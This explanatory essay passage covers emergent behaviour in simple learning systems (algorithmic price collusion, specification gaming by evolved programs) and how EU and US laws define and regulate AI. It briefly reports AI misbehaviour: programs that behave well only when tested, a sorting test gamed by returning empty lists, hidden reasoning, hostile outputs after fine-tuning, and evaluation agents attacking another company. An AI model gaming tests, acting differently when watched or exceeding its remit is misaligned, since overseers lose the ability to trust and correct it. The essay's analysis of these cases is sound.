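In the basic version, two programs each chose among 15 prices and received both prices from the previous period. That makes 15 × 15 = 225 situations and 3,375 entries per program. At first they mostly tried prices at random, and later they mostly picked the price with the highest *Q*. They couldn't communicate, and each was set to maximise only its own profit. Their prices usually ended up well above the competitive level, and their profits were typically 70–90% of the way from competitive to monopoly profits.

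A smaller example shows how such prices can hold. Two petrol stations each charge a high or a low price every week. If both charge high, each earns $10,000. If both charge low, each earns $4,000. If only one charges low, it earns $13,000 and the other $1,000. In any single week, charging low pays better whatever the other station does. But with *δ* = 0.95, both stations' programs could arrive at this table, in thousands of dollars:

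| Last week's prices | *Q* for high | *Q* for low |
|---|---|---|
| Both high | 200 | 197.3 |
| Both low | 200 | 197.3 |
| One high, one low | 185.3 | 194 |

After a week in which both charged high, undercutting brings in 13 now but leads to the last row, where both charge low for a week, so its total value is 13 + 0.95 × 194 = 197.3. That week of low prices makes undercutting worth less than staying high, which is worth 10 + 0.95 × 200 = 200. Every entry already agrees with the update rule, so further learning won't change the table.

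A table with 77 for high and 80 for low in every row is just as stable, and it keeps both stations charging the low price forever. The goal and the update rule are the same in both cases. Trial and error determines which table the programs reach, just as random starting values determine which lamp network a developer gets.

Calvano's team checked that their programs had learned something like the first table by forcing one program to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its price in response, and over the next several periods both returned to their earlier prices. It is less certain whether this would happen in a real market. The programs needed about 850,000 periods on average to settle, which is more than 2,300 years if prices change once a day, but under two years if they change every minute.

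### Surprises from evolutionary algorithms

*Evolutionary algorithms* start with a population of candidate designs, score each one, keep the best, make slightly altered copies of those and repeat. They don't need a table or a slope. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a 2018 paper by Joel Lehman and dozens of colleagues, collects stories about the results. In one, Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could move fast, but got tall, rigid ones that reached high speeds by falling over.

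Another story comes from a project that used evolution to repair faulty software. The researchers started with a broken sorting program and a test that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. One evolved program passed the test by returning an empty list every time, since an empty list has nothing out of order.

Charles Ofria wanted to stop small self-copying programs in a simulated world from evolving to reproduce faster, so the system measured each new mutant in a separate test and removed those that had sped up. The population eventually sped up anyway, because it had filled with programs that reproduced slowly in the test and quickly outside it. These programs had no concept of a test. They survived because the system removed only programs that reproduced quickly in the test. The same kind of selection could produce a language model that behaves well only under test conditions.

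A search can produce unintended behaviour without a neural network. Small networks of simple units controlled Sims's creatures, but the sorting program and Ofria's programs were ordinary lists of instructions. In each case, the search selected for high scores, and the score left out something its designer cared about.

### What differs in practice

The systems differ most in the range of actions they can take. Calvano's programs could only pick one of 15 prices. The worst outcome was a bad price, and a regulator could list every option beforehand. An agent built on a language model can write any text, and with tools it can run any command its permissions allow. As with the credit models, the range depends on the job people give the system, though so far only neural networks can handle a range this wide.

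Causes are also easier to trace in the small systems. Anyone who reads the petrol stations' table can see that a low price follows a mismatch, and a programmer would find the fault in the sorting program within minutes. Several teams have spent more than a year studying the cause of emergent misalignment, with access to every parameter of some of the models, and still disagree about parts of it. A model's written reasoning used to help with such investigations, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning.

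Small systems without a neural network can also be hard to trace. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a chip to tell two tones apart. Some of its components had no visible connection to the output, but the circuit stopped working properly when he disabled them, and he never fully explained why.

Repairing unintended behaviour depends on whether anyone can specify what they wanted. The sorting test must also require the output to contain exactly the same numbers as the input. The two conditions together define sorting, so any program that meets them on every list is correct. Pricing is harder to repair. Hiding last week's prices from a program in the petrol example would leave it nothing to punish, but might not bring prices down. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes later found that some Q-learning programs keep prices high even without a memory of past prices, because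 of how they update their estimates. A regulator can still cap the price. A language model talks to millions of people about anything they like, and no one has a definition of good behaviour for it as complete as the one for sorting. Each repair therefore covers the failures that somebody has thought to test and any others that the training happens to correct.

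## How laws separate AI from simpler software

From December 2027, a bank in the European Union that uses an AI system to score loan applicants will have to put the system through a formal assessment and arrange for people to oversee it. These duties will not apply to a program that falls just outside the definition of an AI system, even if it rejects the same applicants.

### What the EU definition covers

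Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions that can influence its surroundings. The Commission's original 2021 proposal included a list of techniques, among them statistical methods in general, but lawmakers dropped the list, and the final definition names no technique.

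The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (29 July 2025) explain how the Commission reads these words. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

On the Commission's reading, most parts of the definition exclude very little. A program is autonomous enough if it works out an output by itself from data that someone typed in. It may adapt after deployment but doesn't have to. Whether a program counts as AI therefore depends almost entirely on the word "infers", which the Commission takes to refer mainly to how developers built the system. A system meets this test if a program derived its model from data, or if it draws conclusions from knowledge that experts encoded. The loan officer's rule of refusing anyone who earns under $30,000 fails because a person wrote the whole rule.

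The guidelines give examples on both sides:

| Inside the definition | Outside it |
|---|---|
| Spam filters and fraud detectors trained on labelled examples | Database systems that sort or filter records by set criteria |
| Clustering used to find new drugs | Sales dashboards and other descriptive statistics |
| Language models | Chess programs that search ahead with a formula people wrote |
| Early expert systems for medical diagnosis | Forecasts that only repeat a past average |

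Machine learning starts out on the left of the table, with or without neural networks. The last two rows are harder to explain, because expert systems and classical chess programs both run on rules that people wrote, and the guidelines even list search among the techniques that count as AI. The law-firm blog Data Protection Report, which reviewed the draft version, found no obvious logic behind the examples.

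The guidelines acknowledge that a program that predicts an average may technically use machine learning, but exclude it "due to its performance", a criterion that is not in Article 3(1). An average is also the simplest possible linear regression, with a constant *b*₀ and no inputs. Adding one input, such as late payments, makes it an ordinary linear regression, whose legal status is much less clear.

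### Is logistic regression AI?

In December 2024 the European Commission told EU governments that logistic regression counts as AI under the AI Act, according to *Inside the financial sector's uphill battle to escape the EU's AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2024). Banks, which use the technique widely for credit scoring, were lobbying for an exclusion at the time. Two months later the first version of the Commission's guidelines seemed to grant one, "as requested by the financial sectors", according to *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Leaseurope, which lobbies for leasing companies, says that it and other financial groups helped to shift the Commission's position.

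The scope of the guidelines' exemption is puzzling. It covers systems that improve mathematical optimisation, or that speed up or approximate established optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods". Fitting a regression is itself an optimisation problem, so on a narrow reading the passage exempts software that does this faster, and leaves open whether a fitted model used to judge people is also exempt. The Commission's examples are consistent with this reading. One is a model that speeds up weather forecasts by approximating the behaviour of clouds, and another allocates a satellite's bandwidth.

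On a broad reading, regression models themselves are exempt. The next sentence supports this reading, because it says that "those models" can infer but don't go beyond basic data processing. It gives many years of use as a possible sign that a system doesn't go beyond such processing.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) defends the narrow reading. Its *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) points out that the same passage exempts adjustments that make a system run better, but not adjustments to its "decision making models". A logistic regression that decides who gets a welfare benefit would involve the second kind, so the Act covers it. ICCL also calls the appeal to a method's age bizarre.

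ICCL has the better argument on the text. The guidelines describe basic data processing as involving no learning or modelling at any stage, but a program learns the coefficients of a regression from data. Decision trees have also been in use for more than 40 years, and the guidelines don't exempt them. Since logistic regression is also a neural network with one unit, under the broad reading, whether the same fitted model counts as AI could depend on what its developer calls it. However, the lobbying history suggests that the Commission meant the broad reading.

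The German Association of Actuaries' *DAV Calls for Legal Clarification* (2026) makes the most detailed case for an exemption. It argues that generalised linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression, lack autonomy, adaptiveness and the ability to infer, because experts specify the equation and nothing in it changes until they update it. This reasoning would also apply to neural networks, whose parameters usually stay fixed after training. Adaptiveness is also optional in the legal definition of AI, so a model can qualify without it.

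The association is on firmer ground when it argues from readability. Its example is a formula for the expected number of claims on a motor policy:

log(claims) = −3.50 − 0.025 × age + 0.000045 × mileage + 0.18 × regional class + 0.14 × vehicle class

An extra ten years of age multiplies expected claims by e^−0.25, or about 0.78, whatever the other values are. A neural network fitted to the same artificial data produced an irregular surface, with local rises and dips that nobody could infer from its parameters. The association argues that insurers lose a reason to choose the readable model if the law imposes the same duties for both.

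That is a good reason to set lighter duties for regression, which lawmakers could do while still classifying it as AI. The European Central Bank proposed something like this in March 2026. According to the consultancy iason, the bank wanted regression models used in credit scoring generally not to count as high-risk.

The dispute remained open through the summer of 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), adopted on 8 July, amended many parts of the AI Act but not its definition of an AI system. In April, the German Banking Industry Committee had warned in *Key Considerations for the Implementation of the AI Act* (2026) of signs that the EU's AI Office might bring common statistical methods back into that definition. In July, the Actuarial Association of Europe (2026) was still asking the Commission to confirm that the definition excludes them.

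### Separate rules for general-purpose models

The AI Act regulates systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025). Under the Act, a chatbot is a system and the trained network inside it is a model. A model is general-purpose if it displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

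Because that is vague, separate Commission guidelines from July 2025 add a rule of thumb. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that only transcribes speech doesn't count, however much computation went into it.

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is as capable as the most advanced ones. Its developer must also assess and reduce large-scale risks to society and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add models below this threshold. The 2026 amendment didn't change the threshold.

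California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Its strictest requirements apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same two thresholds because lawmakers amended it to match California's law.

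Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. The same formula works for logistic regression if we count loans instead of tokens:

| Model | Parameters | Training examples processed | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 100 passes through a million loans | 100 | 100 million loans | 6 × 10¹⁰ |
| LLaMA-13B (2023) | 13 billion | 1 trillion tokens | 8 × 10²² |
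| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion tokens | 3 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion tokens | 4 × 10²⁵ |

Llama 3.1 is above the EU's higher threshold but below the American one. A regression fitted to a bank's loans will be below all of these thresholds.

### Four systems under these rules

| System | AI system in the EU? | High-risk in the EU? | Covered as a large general model? |
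|---|---|---|---|
| Database filter | No | No | No |
| Logistic-regression credit scorer | Disputed | Yes, if it is AI | No |
| Boosted-tree fraud detector | Yes | No, if detecting fraud is its main purpose | No |
| Frontier language model | Yes, once it is part of a product | Depends on its use and marketing | Yes, above each law's threshold |

The filter does not count as AI under the law even if the bank uses it to refuse everyone who earns under $30,000. EU data-protection law may still apply, because it restricts important decisions about people that a computer makes alone, whatever method it uses.

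The regression dispute matters most for credit scoring, because the Act lists judging people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. Some listed systems can be exempt from the high-risk rules if they do only a narrow or preparatory task, but DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) notes that systems that profile people can never be. The same fitted equation therefore carries either some of the Act's heaviest duties or none, depending on how the dispute is resolved. A scorer already in use may also stay exempt for years, since Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the high-risk rules will apply to older systems only if their design changes significantly.

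The fraud detector is clearly AI and is harder to interpret than the credit scorer, yet the Act regulates it less strictly because of an exception for detecting financial fraud. DLA Piper reports that the Commission reads this exception narrowly. If the bank also used the detector's output to judge whether customers could repay a loan, the exception would probably no longer apply.

A language model has no single purpose by which to classify it. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, which DLA Piper summarises, a product marketed for almost any use counts as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in all its materials. An exclusion in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. A bank that uses a general chatbot to score applicants may take on a provider's legal duties.

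### Four ways to draw the line

A definition of AI based on *technique* is easy to apply, because a regulator only has to check what kind of model a system uses. It can also reward firms for choosing models that people can read. But a readable model can still treat people unfairly, for instance by using postcodes that partly reveal ethnicity. A rule that covered neural networks and exempted regression would apply to a network that focuses a camera but not to a regression that refuses mortgages. It would also be hard to apply to systems that combine techniques. The German Banking Industry Committee accepts that logistic regression can be the last step of a larger learning system, as it often is in a neural network, and wants regulators to judge the system as a whole. Its proposed test is whether "data-driven" mechanisms shape the decision, which they also do in a stand-alone regression.

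A major advantage of using *computation* as a threshold is that developers can calculate it before training starts. It also exempts small firms and universities, which can't afford runs of this size. But computation is a crude measure of ability. LLaMA-13B beat GPT-3 on MMLU with about a quarter of the computation, so a threshold of 10²³ operations would have covered GPT-3 but not the stronger LLaMA-13B. As training methods improve, more capable models will fall below any fixed threshold. A threshold based on training also doesn't account for anything developers add to a finished model.

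Lawmakers set these thresholds out of concern about a model's abilities, but nobody can measure those directly until the model exists, and forecasts for particular tasks are unreliable. Breadth, which the EU uses, is also a poor stand-in for danger. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that a narrow drug-design model had proposed 40,000 potentially toxic molecules in under six hours. Ability tests can also miss changes in behaviour, such as GPT-4o's hostile answers after fine-tuning on insecure code.

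For the bank's customers, use is the best criterion. Being wrongly refused a loan harms an applicant just as much when the model has only three coefficients. The AI Act mostly classifies AI systems by use, and its guidelines say that the vast majority face no requirements under it. But classifying by use requires someone to decide what the system is for. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an evaluation. They had no customers, and nobody intended them to attack another company.

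No single criterion works for both the credit scorer and those agents. Classifying systems by their use works well for the credit scorer, but the agents also call for some measure of ability, even one as rough as the amount of computation. The EU combines the two criteria. Its definition was not supposed to depend on technique, but the passage on regression made technique relevant again, which has caused much of the confusion.

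### Emergence and unpredictability in these laws

None of these laws uses emergence to decide what counts as AI. The EU definition doesn't require a system to be unpredictable, non-linear or hard to control, and a small decision tree can satisfy it. The closest thing to such a requirement comes from lobbying by the German Banking Industry Committee, which argues for exempting logistic regression partly because it is much less likely than a neural network to behave unexpectedly.

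Emergent behaviour appears among the reasons for regulating large models. The AI Act's introductory text acknowledges that people may understand a model's full capabilities better after its release, and lists unintended problems of control among the possible risks. California's law requires developers to report certain incidents in which a model deceives them to get around their controls, or loss of control over the model injures someone. These provisions cover what a model might do, whether or not its developer predicted it.

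The laws tend to base responsibility on foreseeability. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" one. The EU's 2026 amendment bans AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. If a system wasn't intended for this, the ban applies only when such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. A developer could defend itself by showing that nobody could have foreseen the output. That defence weakens once users report the problem, because the required safeguards include correcting observed or reported misuse.
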